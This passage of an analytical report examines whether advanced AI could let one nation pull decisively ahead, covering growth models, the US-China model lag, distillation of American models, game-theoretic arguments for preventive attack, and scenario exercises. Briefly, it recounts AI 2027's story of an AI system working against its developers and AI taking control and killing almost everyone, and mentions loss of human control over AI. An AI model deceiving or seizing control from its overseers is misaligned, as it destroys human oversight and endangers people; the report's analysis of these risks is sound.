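| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

Denial works far better when the lead comes from investment and deployment, partly because of how the simulation is set up. Strong denial lowers λT by only 0.06, while positive values of λT average about 0.25, so the simulated policy does little to reduce the main cause of an explosive lead. The results don't show that a policy aimed directly at automated research would fail.

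The model supports early action against some kinds of lead, but not all. When the lead came from self-reinforcing technology, strong denial prevented the hundredfold gap in about a quarter of runs if it began early, twice the success rate of waiting until the gap was fivefold. For leads with other causes, denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, and its intensity mattered more. Sytsma's conclusion that timing matters more than intensity is therefore too broad.

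In the model, a policy that changes the parameters enough to make the lead shrink eventually works at any size of gap. Early action helps mainly because the leader is further from the threshold. If the log gap grows by 25% a year, a twofold lead takes about seven and a half years to become hundredfold, while a fivefold lead takes about four. The model doesn't represent the possibility that a real follower might lose its best researchers and suppliers and be unable to recover even with the right policy.

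### Testing the assumptions

The model treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour. Sytsma relaxes this in an appendix and concludes that imperfect substitution need not prevent a decisive advantage. The appendix's formula for labour per person is

(1 + A^ε)^(1/ε), with ε = (σ − 1)/σ,

where A is the amount of AI labour per worker, measured in human equivalents, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose the follower's AI does as much work as its people, and the leader's does 99 times as much as its own.

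| Elasticity between people and AI | Leader's labour compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 50 times |
| 2 | 30 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |

Sytsma argues that the damping effect of imperfect substitution disappears once AI is widespread. This is true only if the elasticity of substitution is above 1, because below 1 human work limits output. A country could still pull ahead through technology (T), because the model assumes that T raises the productivity of every worker without limit, including people whose jobs AI cannot do. When the elasticity is below 1, the argument depends mostly on this strong assumption.

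Holding the parameters constant causes another problem. Sytsma notes that a follower may copy faster when it has more to copy, which would turn unlimited divergence into a large but stable gap. In the two-gap example with b = 0.15, suppose each gap decayed at 0.1 plus 0.05 times its own size. The leader's technology and deployment would then each settle at about 2.7 times the follower's level. A comment on Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that copying could instead fall behind, because spying, leaks and the gradual spread of ideas happen at human speed and would not become a hundred times faster if the leader's progress did. Both could be true at different stages, with copying keeping up until AI does most of the research.

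The last assumption is that AI systems are reliable and stay under human control. If that assumption fails, a leader may have to hold back systems it has already built, which weakens the link from technology to deployment. Halving ρ in the two-gap example cuts growth in the lead from 5% a year to 0.6%. The need to hold systems back is no longer a remote possibility. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have supported some form of slowdown after AI systems behaved unpredictably, although neither Washington nor Beijing seems willing to pursue one.

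A slowdown by the leader doesn't necessarily let its rival take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese companies would also lose newer American models to learn from. If American companies delayed each release by six months, the true gap might stay about the same. Limits on American computing power would shrink the American lead, but probably not eliminate it. The argument is strongest for a modest slowdown, because during a long one the rival could build up its own chips and research.

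### Growth that stops at a resource limit

In Sytsma's equations, money can always buy more hardware. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, start from physical resources instead. They define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI. They describe national capability as built up from server cabinets to data centres to total computing power. Each cabinet needs AI chips, electricity and water, while developing new models also takes skilled staff and data.

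Growth in the model creates shortages, which prompt investment, but new supply arrives after a delay. A country with plenty of chips can still stall because it lacks electricity. Capability therefore follows an S-curve that levels off at the resource limit. Foreign chips, staff or AI models can raise the limit, and an adversary can lower it by cutting off supplies or attacking infrastructure.

Clancy and Naugle describe these relationships in diagrams but haven't yet simulated them. A simple logistic calculation shows how the limits change the competition. Suppose the leader starts with 4 units of capability and the follower with 2, both initially grow at a rate of about 0.5 a year, and the leader's limit is 100.

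| Years | Leader's capability relative to the follower's, equal limits | Follower's limit is half | Follower's limit is a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The head start eventually stops mattering, and the ratio between the two economies settles at the ratio of their limits. If the limits are equal, the leader's advantage shrinks as a ratio from the start, but the absolute gap grows from 2 units to about 14 in year 5 before falling. Early data could support a claim of convergence if measured as a ratio, or of divergence if measured as an absolute gap.

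The weakness of this approach is that the limits may change. Clancy and Naugle leave out more efficient training and better chip design, either of which would let a country do more with the same electricity. Their S-curve is more convincing for the next few years, because power stations and factories take time to build, while Sytsma's reinvestment loop matters more over decades.

### How closely Chinese models follow

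The gap between American and Chinese AI models is the best available evidence on convergence. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, American developers have made every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. ChinaTalk adds about two months to this gap because American companies often hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do.

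By Epoch AI's figures, open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points since January 2026. But at Epoch AI's trend of about 14 points a year, gaining 8 points should take about seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that such measures disagree because scores rise in jumps as developers release new models. The lag therefore depends on whether the analyst compares a trailing model with the leading model just above its score or just below it. Fitting a smooth trend to each country's models avoids that choice.

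Percentages can mislead even more. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* put China's gap with the US at around 3%, the lowest on record. War on the Rocks cites a similar 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, down from 17% in 2023. That figure comes from Arena, which rates models by which of two answers users prefer. If the best model's rating is about 1,500, a 2.7% gap means users prefer it to its rival roughly 56% of the time. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports a different index, on which the best American model scored 65 in November and the best Chinese one 47, which is 28% lower. None of these percentages can be converted directly into a lead in months or an amount of money.

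A seven-month lag is surprisingly short given the difference in computing power. ChinaTalk cites the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which estimates that leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, and that this alone should put them 13 months ahead. The estimate fits the formula

lead in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) / ln(annual growth in effective compute),

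with effective compute growing 13-fold a year. Halving the American advantage to eightfold would shorten the lead by only about three months.

The think tank attributes the missing six and a half months to distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's claim that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions for this purpose. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* mentions other forms of copying, such as gossip, researchers changing jobs, and reconstruction from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release.

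The share due to distillation is uncertain because it depends on the compute ratio. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing clusters by performance in May 2025, and China had 15%. At that ratio of five to one, the formula predicts a lead of seven and a half months without any copying. National totals differ from what leading companies can use, and the data are older, but the comparison shows how little evidence there is to distinguish the two explanations.

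Recent restrictions may provide a better test. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. The United States has also tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has delayed releases as a result, and that the lag could grow to nine months. If the lag settles between nine and 13 months, copying was important but the lead has only moved to a new level, whereas divergence would mean that the lag keeps growing. Each additional month of lag would require a compute ratio about 24% larger, according to the formula.

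### From better models to income and power

A country can be only months ahead of its rival in AI capability but much further ahead in sales. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones, but that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. This fits Sytsma's warning that countries can converge in capability while the leader pulls ahead in income and infrastructure.

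Company revenue is a poor measure of national benefit, however, because users keep much of the value of cheap or free models. El Financiero describes a test in which seven models built the same online coffee shop. Most produced a fully working site, but the cost was $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with the Chinese Kimi K3 and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. The American start-up Polsia cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. For tasks that both models can do, a user may lose nothing by choosing the one that is seven months behind. Segal notes that countries such as India, Japan and South Korea hope that using AI widely will matter as much as inventing it.

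If a follower's whole economy stayed exactly seven months behind, the income gap would depend on how fast both economies grew.

| Annual growth | Leader's extra income from a seven-month lead |
|---|---|
| 3% | 1.7% |
| 15% | 8.5% |
| 30% | 17% |
| 100% | 50% |

Each month of lead produces a larger economic gap when growth is faster, but none of these gaps is close to a hundredfold. At 30% annual growth, a follower with an economy one hundredth the size of the leader's would be about 17½ years behind. A scenario that starts with today's lag and ends with a hundredfold gap needs a reason why the follower could no longer keep up by copying the leader.

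Income is also different from usable power. Sytsma's model traces income gaps but leaves out alliances and military force. A country a hundred times richer than its rival could still be unable to coerce it if the rival had nuclear weapons, and a rival that expected to fall that far behind might act before that happened. Slow adoption can also erase a lead. If a country is seven months ahead in developing AI models, but its armed forces take 24 months to field a new model and its rival's take 12, it will field an equivalent model five months after its rival.

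Clancy and Naugle propose measuring national AI power by a country's computing capacity and number of advanced models, and separately calculating how much of each it controls itself. The distinction matters because a foreign supplier can withdraw rented chips in a crisis. Physical control doesn't guarantee access either, and they point out that Iran deliberately struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, causing regional outages. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead over China would be enough. A single figure would be hard to give, because a lead long enough to test a new model safely may be far too short to replace a destroyed data centre.

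## How expected growth changes what rival states do beforehand

In Sytsma's simulations, the follower takes countermeasures only when the leader is already five times as rich. A government that expected such a gap could act years earlier, while it was still strong. An analyst who models rising capability therefore also has to work out what each government expects at each date. If both governments keep the same policy throughout, the scenario leaves out every attack, arms programme or treaty made in response to systems not yet built.

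### Why promises of restraint can fail

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why rational states may still fight. The first is private information, since each side knows its own strength best and has a reason to bluff about it. The second is the commitment problem, since no higher authority can make a state keep a bargain that it later has the power to break.

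A rising state might gladly promise to keep its future demands modest in return for peace now. But both sides know that once it is stronger, it will do better by demanding more. The declining state may then attack even if it is sure that its rival would never attack first, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

Fearon uses the example of 1914, when German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans, and nobody could have enforced a Russian promise not to. Fearon doesn't claim that this caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but it made them more willing to risk war.

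Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalizes the idea. Bargaining breaks down when the rising state's power grows more from one period to the next than the two sides would save by not fighting, so large, rapid shifts are the dangerous ones. Powell applies the same condition to bargaining over sources of power, such as strategic territory. Advanced AI chips are arguably another, because selling them to a rival today increases what the rival can demand later.

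### A two-period example

Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in each of two periods, and both periods count equally. The rising state would win a war today with a probability of 20%. War destroys 10% of the value in both periods, and the winner keeps the rest. By attacking now, the declining state gets on average

2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.44.

If it waits, the most the rising state can offer is everything in the first period. By the second period, the rising state would win a war with probability p. It could get 0.9 × p by fighting, so it will accept no less. The declining state's total from waiting is therefore at most

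1 + (1 − 0.9p) = 2 − 0.9p.

Attacking is better for the declining state when 1.44 is greater than 2 − 0.9p, which happens when p is above about 62%. At that point the rising state's peaceful share would be 56%. The war is wasteful, because the declining state expects 1.44 from fighting and the rising state expects 0.36. Both would do better under a binding deal that gave them 1.5 and 0.5, but the rising state cannot commit to one.

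The threshold is 62% if the declining state can still dictate terms in the second period, and 51% if the rising state dictates them, as in Fearon's version. It also depends on how destructive the war is and how long the new balance of power lasts.

| Share of value that war destroys | New balance lasts as long as the old one | Three times as long | Permanently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 34% | 25% |
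| 10% | 62% | 41% | 31% |
| 20% | 90% | 60% | 45% |
| 30% | never | 84% | 63% |
| 50% | never | never | never |

Each cell shows how high the rising state's expected chance of victory must be before its rival gains by attacking now. If war does little damage and the advantage would last, a rise from 20% to about 25% is enough. The rival doesn't gain by attacking when war destroys half of what is at stake, even if it is certain to be defeated later.

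Research on AI reaches a similar conclusion. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what makes preventive attack more likely. According to a later version of the paper, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, the odds are highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's lead to last.

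### When the growth rate is uncertain

To connect the example to a capability path, suppose the second period starts in twelve months, the rising state's odds of winning double whenever its AI time horizon doubles, and its rival does not improve. Nobody has established such a link between test results and victory, so the numbers are only illustrative. A 20% chance means odds of one to four.

| Doubling time | Chance of winning after twelve months | Better choice for the declining state |
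|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 45% | Wait |
| 4 months | 67% | Attack |
| 89 days | 81% | Attack |

The difference between METR's long-run doubling time and several recent estimates is thus enough to turn peace into war in this example.

Suppose the declining state thinks the doubling time is either seven months or four. If it will learn its rival's true strength before they bargain next year, its choice now depends only on the average of the two outcomes. It attacks now if it considers the four-month rate more than 79% likely, so doubt makes it more willing to wait.

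Uncertainty about a rival's growth is more dangerous if the rival's strength stays hidden. Suppose the declining state considers the two rates equally likely. Next year it can offer 60%, which its rival would accept in either case, or about 41%, which its rival would accept only if growth had been slow. The lower offer is better for the declining state on average, so it makes that one, and war follows if growth was fast. This prospect makes waiting less attractive, so the declining state attacks immediately if it considers the four-month rate more than 52% likely, compared with 79% when it expects to learn its rival's true strength.

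### Racing towards dominance or defeat

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) projects what states would do if they fail to agree on preventing dangerous AI. It assumes that access to AI outweighs every other source of power, and that once AI automates most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. In this scenario, superpowers race until one state dominates the world, people lose control of AI and face extinction or permanent disempowerment, or a state that is falling behind starts a war to stop the leader.

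War is likely in this account if AI progress is predictable or easy to observe, because rivals can then tell that their position will worsen the longer they wait. Middle powers can neither compete nor force the superpowers to stop. They can back one superpower and hope it wins, but even if it does, they would have no protection against it.

In the terms of the example, the paper makes the strong assumptions that p is close to 100% and that the new balance is permanent. A lead keeps widening only if AI greatly speeds up its own development, which nobody has shown, and an advantage in the laboratory still has to reach the armed forces. The paper's claim that fast scenarios are easier to predict because one factor decides the outcome holds only if that factor outweighs adoption, geography and nuclear weapons.

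In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from similar premises and argue that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. The case for an American crash programme assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put survival first. But if so, rival governments have a reason to attack the programme before it succeeds.

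Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid that danger. The rival might not understand the stakes, which contradicts the argument for racing. The programme might stay secret, which is unlikely at the necessary scale. Or the rival might expect to win, in which case the race is close and American victory is far from assured. Even if the programme succeeded, its owner might lose control of a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces, or whoever controlled the system might gain enough power at home to end liberal democracy.

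The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a rival would be willing to attack a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman suggest that it might hope to keep the conflict limited by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Suppose a limited war destroys 10% of what is at stake, but any war might escalate and destroy everything. In the two-period example, a chance of escalation above about 15% makes attacking worse than waiting, however fast the rival's target grows. If the new balance of power would be permanent, the threshold is about 38%. A government would probably be more cautious than these averages imply, since it could not recover from the worst outcome.

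### Whether states would keep to a pause

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to a race and will race only if it expects the other to. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, in which states race even though they expect to lose by racing, because coming second would be worse. Voluntary pauses are unlikely to work in this model because they leave the payoffs unchanged.

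Suppose the winner of a race expects a loss of 10, the loser a loss of 30, and neither loses anything if both stop. A state will race if it expects its rival to race, but it has no reason to continue if it is sure its rival has stopped. The outcome then depends on whether each side can check what the other is doing. If winning instead brought a net gain, a state might cheat even on a rival it trusted. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and loss of control to game models could create conditions for cooperation.

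Katzke and Futerman think checking is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the wider economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). They argue that military and civilian AI are deeply integrated and often work identically, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware.

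Vaynman and Volpe's description fits today's industry better. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded military AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which also serve the public. A superintelligence project could become easier to recognise if a government moved it into separate facilities, but by then states might have little time left to negotiate.

### Threatening sabotage or limiting one's own power

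Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states should deter a race by threatening sabotage. They call the result mutually assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutually assured destruction. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes it as a situation in which any state that made an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI would face preventive sabotage by its rivals. This works only if rivals notice the bid in time and can disable it, and the target does not respond by starting a larger war.

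Sabotage does less damage than war, so the threat is easier to believe. For the same reason, states would be tempted to use it against smaller advances. If an attack destroys only 5% of what is at stake, the threshold in the example falls from 62% to 51%, or to 25% for a permanent shift. The example also assumes that one attack is enough. If the target can rebuild its data centres within a year, the attack only delays it, and the attacker may have to strike again, risking escalation each time.

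*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive attack as a basis for stability and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. A further problem, Karl Mueller argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations can stay covert, and a victim that cannot identify the attacker cannot credibly threaten to punish it. Sabotage might then become routine instead of remaining a threat that deters rivals.

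*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers whether the United States could instead convince rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A penalty for breaking that promise might seem heavy today but mean little to a country that had gained overwhelming power. Leaders also change, and so do their aims once dominance comes within reach. Public promises are weak because American voters may not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary. A more promising option is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes the feared attack difficult or impossible. Fearon had already noted that a rising state can have good reason to give away or limit some of its new strength.

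Rivals don't have to believe such a commitment completely. Suppose that without restraint the rising state would reach a 90% chance of winning, and that restraint would limit its demands to those of a state with a 20% chance. In the two-period example, the declining state waits if it thinks the commitment is at least 40% likely to hold. If the new balance would be permanent, the declining state waits only if it thinks the commitment is at least 84% likely to hold. This supports Patell and Guest's point that restraint is easier to demonstrate when rivals doubt that dominance is possible or expect it to be temporary.

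Resilience requires less trust. RAND's proposed "AGI Rideout" strategy would make the American AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against rapidly improving enemy forces, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down. Better defences lower the rising state's chance of winning a war, so they reduce the fear behind a preventive attack. But they can also alarm a rival if they look like preparation for surviving its retaliation.

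### Whether a faster race could be safer

Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that moving quickly to AGI could make the world more stable. In her view, the main danger is the long period beforehand, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises under deep uncertainty. AGI might help leaders avoid such crises by simulating how an opponent would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

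She assumes moderate transparency, meaning that governments can observe signs of progress such as test results and the scale of computing. She acknowledges that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up while its rival stays secretive. Miles Brundage, another contributor, objects that speed itself leads developers to cut corners. He points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did so.

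The two-period example supports the openness part of Kreps's case. When the declining state expects to learn its rival's true strength, it needs to be far more certain of fast growth before it attacks. Faster growth has the opposite effect, because shortening the doubling time from seven months to four pushes the rising state past the threshold for attack. A quick transition leaves governments fewer years in which to misjudge each other, but also less time to adjust to each shift in power.

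Openness prevents wars that would start from a mistaken belief in fast growth, but it can cause a war when that belief is correct, because the declining state attacks if everyone can see that the four-month rate is real. This explains how Kreps can see observable progress as calming while *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* treats it as a cause of war.

### What governments see and believe

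Most of these arguments assume that rivals can see the growth path and believe in it. Even specialists find it hard to see, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, and outsiders find it harder still when companies hold models back. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so governments are likely to disagree about how it affects the balance of power. A state could also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces.

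A government that sees rapid AI progress may still doubt that this progress will decide a war. In his contribution to the 2025 collection, Fearon argues that AGI will not allow a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against such a power. The defender can use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a weapon, and the attacker can never test its plan realistically. If he is right, war between nuclear powers remains so destructive that it falls in the bottom row of the first table, where a preventive attack is never worthwhile.

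That is the most convincing reason to think such a war unlikely, but it applies only to governments that share Fearon's view. Mueller stresses that decisions depend on what leaders believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. For example, Patell and Guest describe how Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which had built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A rival could react the same way to a commercial system that the US military had no plans to use.

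The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's statement in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he believes first movers gain a lasting advantage. They also judge that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Washington has tightened the rules on Chinese companies' access to chips, a much less drastic way to slow a rival than force. Iran's strikes on Amazon data centres in March showed that AI infrastructure can be attacked, but they are weak evidence of what one nuclear power would do to another. So far, expected growth seems to have influenced trade and industrial policy more than decisions about war.

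Those decisions could change faster than the technology does. A scenario should therefore give each government its own belief about how AI capability will grow, separate from the true path, and specify what would make the government revise that belief. Suppose AI capability doubles every four months, but a rival believes it doubles every seven. In the example, one convincing demonstration or intelligence report would raise the leader's expected chance of winning from 45% to 67% overnight. This could cause a crisis even if no AI system had improved that day.

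## Written scenarios and tabletop exercises with rising capability

No existing model covers AI research, employment, military strength and the beliefs of rival governments together, so analysts who want to cover all of them have to use judgement to connect them. Some write several contrasting scenarios, some write a single scenario in detail, and others run tabletop exercises, in which they describe a crisis to participants and ask what they would do.

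### Sets of contrasting scenarios

The UK's official scenarios are in the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which updates a 2023 exercise. For the 2023 version, the office consulted over 70 experts, chose five critical uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. The team tested every outcome against every other and dropped the implausible combinations, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

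The 2026 edition treats job losses separately from adoption, so it has six uncertainties, each with a score from 1 to 5.

| Scenario | Capability | Access to AI | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
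| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A score of 1 means the lowest plausible outcome in 2030, not today's level. Even in the Slow Burn scenario, AI writes nearly all code.

Scenarios with the same capability score can have very different economic results. In both the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, companies hand whole projects to AI, and only half of the displaced workers find new jobs. Lower wages and higher unemployment then reduce consumer spending, which cancels almost all the growth that AI would have brought to the UK. The written scenario includes this effect, which the Anthropic Institute's model omits, but can't establish how large it would be.

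Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score, and progress slows after 2028 in both, but for different reasons. In Slow Burn, developers run into limits on computing power, data and current AI designs. In Open Frontier, geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains and makes computing power scarce, so a security crisis slows AI progress.

The office describes its middle trajectory as a continuation of current trends, but it is unclear which trend it means. It reports that the time horizon for software tasks rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which implies a doubling every three months. Its evidence review, however, gives a doubling time of about seven months. By 2030, AI on this trajectory completes tasks that could take a person "a month or longer". Even at METR's slow doubling time of 196 days, a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 would grow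 to about 11 months of full-time work by January 2030. The office says that it did not simply extrapolate any benchmark, and "or longer" could include 11 months, but a horizon of only one month would mean that progress had slowed.

The set also has no scenario in which AI keeps improving but adoption stays low. Adoption scores 4 or 5 in all three scenarios where AI progress continues or accelerates, because the office generally assumes that better AI leads to wider use. The office acknowledges that capability could instead far outpace adoption, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A department that tests its plans against only these five scenarios could therefore overlook a likely future.

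None of the scenarios has a stated likelihood, and none includes a response by the UK government. Departments can therefore use them as a baseline, adding their own policies to see what changes. Other governments do respond in the scenarios. In Take-Off, the leading American companies become a public-private partnership and China nationalises its AI sector, while Britain does nothing as unemployment passes recession levels. Leaving out a British response also makes the scenarios a poor guide to what would actually happen in Britain.

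The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenario set for its own planning. It kept the three scenarios with more capable AI and assumed high capability. This made the exercise more manageable but removed most of the variation in capability in the original set.

The Centre for Future Generations narrowed down its combinations in a similar way, using a method called morphological analysis. For example, it discards the combination of a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead unless a multilateral agreement exists. It defines a clear front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and a narrow American lead as a gap of less than a year between the best American and Chinese developers. Both cannot be true if the front-runner is American, but under a multilateral agreement the front-runner could be an international project.

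This rule fixes three of the nine yes-or-no factors, so it removes 64 (2⁶) of the 512 combinations. The Centre's rule against an escalating rivalry without automated AI research fixes only two factors and removes 128. Since 16 combinations break both rules, 336 remain.

The front-runner rule removes a consistent future along with the contradictory ones. If a Chinese developer were a year ahead, there would be a clear front-runner and no American lead, which, read literally, counts as an American lead of less than a year.

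The Centre left out other combinations to keep the set short and relevant. It dropped futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, not because it considered those futures unlikely. The set is therefore not evidence that open models usually lead to disaster.

The team sorted the remaining combinations into about ten groups, drafted each as a year-by-year account and revised the drafts using comments from 20 experts. This produced five main scenarios with different endings: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. The first draft assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict. Experts suggested that rival states might settle into a long standoff instead, and the published Arms Race scenario includes both endings.

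Events in these stories also change how fast computing power grows. The largest training runs initially grow 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off, and growth gradually slows in every scenario. In the ending called Hot War, an invasion of Taiwan slows it further. In Decentralised Mayhem, growth rises above its trend in 2029 because developers rush to build closed models that can limit AI-driven cyberattacks. The analysts set these changes by hand, so the numbers are weak evidence, but the stories usefully illustrate that conflict can either slow AI down or speed it up.

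### One story, written period by period

AI 2027 gives up this breadth for detail. The team wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then kept working out what would follow until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. After finishing a version that ends in disaster, they wrote a more hopeful branch starting from roughly the same premises.

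The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems set off most of the other events.

| Date in the story | Capability milestone | Economic and military events |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Agent-1 makes progress in AI algorithms 50% faster | A cheaper version upsets the job market for junior programmers, and share prices soar |
| Early 2027 | Agent-2 triples the pace | China steals the model, the United States responds with cyberattacks, and both sides move forces around Taiwan |
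| March to July 2027 | Agent-3 is a superhuman coder | OpenBrain releases a smaller version, and companies almost stop hiring programmers |
| September to October 2027 | Agent-4 is a superhuman AI researcher | A leaked memo warns that the system may be working against its developers, and the government steps in |

A committee then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. If it does, AI systems eventually take control and kill almost everyone. If it slows down, people stay in charge, but very few of them hold power. *AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, summarizes the two endings as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

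The period-by-period method forces the writers to put events in order. In AI 2027, the confrontation over Taiwan begins months before companies almost stop hiring programmers, so the government has to manage a military crisis before it sees the full economic benefits of the technology. A table of results for 2030 would not show that order. But every added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true, even though it may make the story feel more convincing.

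Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a firm prediction. Its authors replied that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their median dates were later. They have since graded the scenario's early predictions and replaced its timeline model with the AI Futures Model.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, objected that the leading AI gains enormous destructive power in the scenario while everyone else's ability to protect themselves barely improves. The dangerous AI also advises the American government and helps run its armed forces, which partly answers the objection, but only if nobody else has good defensive AI. An analyst who thinks others might have it should project defenders' capabilities separately.

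AI 2040 describes "Plan A", an international deal that its authors want governments to adopt. They call the scenario "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race, and humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, which lets dozens of companies around the world catch up and lets governments check that everyone follows the rules. The states also deliberately make it possible to destroy each other's AI computing power.

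The authors chose a story because they think it exposes weak policies. They argue that most AI policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible account of how they would succeed. Writing such an account is a good way to find missing steps and side effects. A policy that passes this test could work, but may still be unlikely to.

AI 2040 is both a recommendation and a conditional forecast. The AI Futures Project says that it does not expect governments to carry out Plan A, but that the effects it describes are predictions of what would happen if they did. Critics such as Krier and Pethokoukis can therefore fairly challenge Plan A's projection of 50% economic growth in 2032. The projection would also be hard to score, because if the two governments make no deal, nobody will find out how much growth a deal would have produced.

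Plan A asks critics to compare it with other existing plans, not with a fantasy in which nobody has to make hard choices. It admits that predicting its effects is like working out how best to fight a third world war, but points out that the US military still finds it worthwhile to game out a war over Taiwan. This is a fair defence of the policy, but it does not help with the growth figure, since a critic can show that a forecast is too high without having a better plan.

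### Games in which people make the decisions

The writer of a scenario chooses what every government does, while in a tabletop exercise the players make at least some of those choices. According to *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND researchers have run hundreds of such simulations. In the security games, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of senior officials who advise the president. A simulated National Security Advisor leads the discussion, staff members present options, and the players recommend a course of action.

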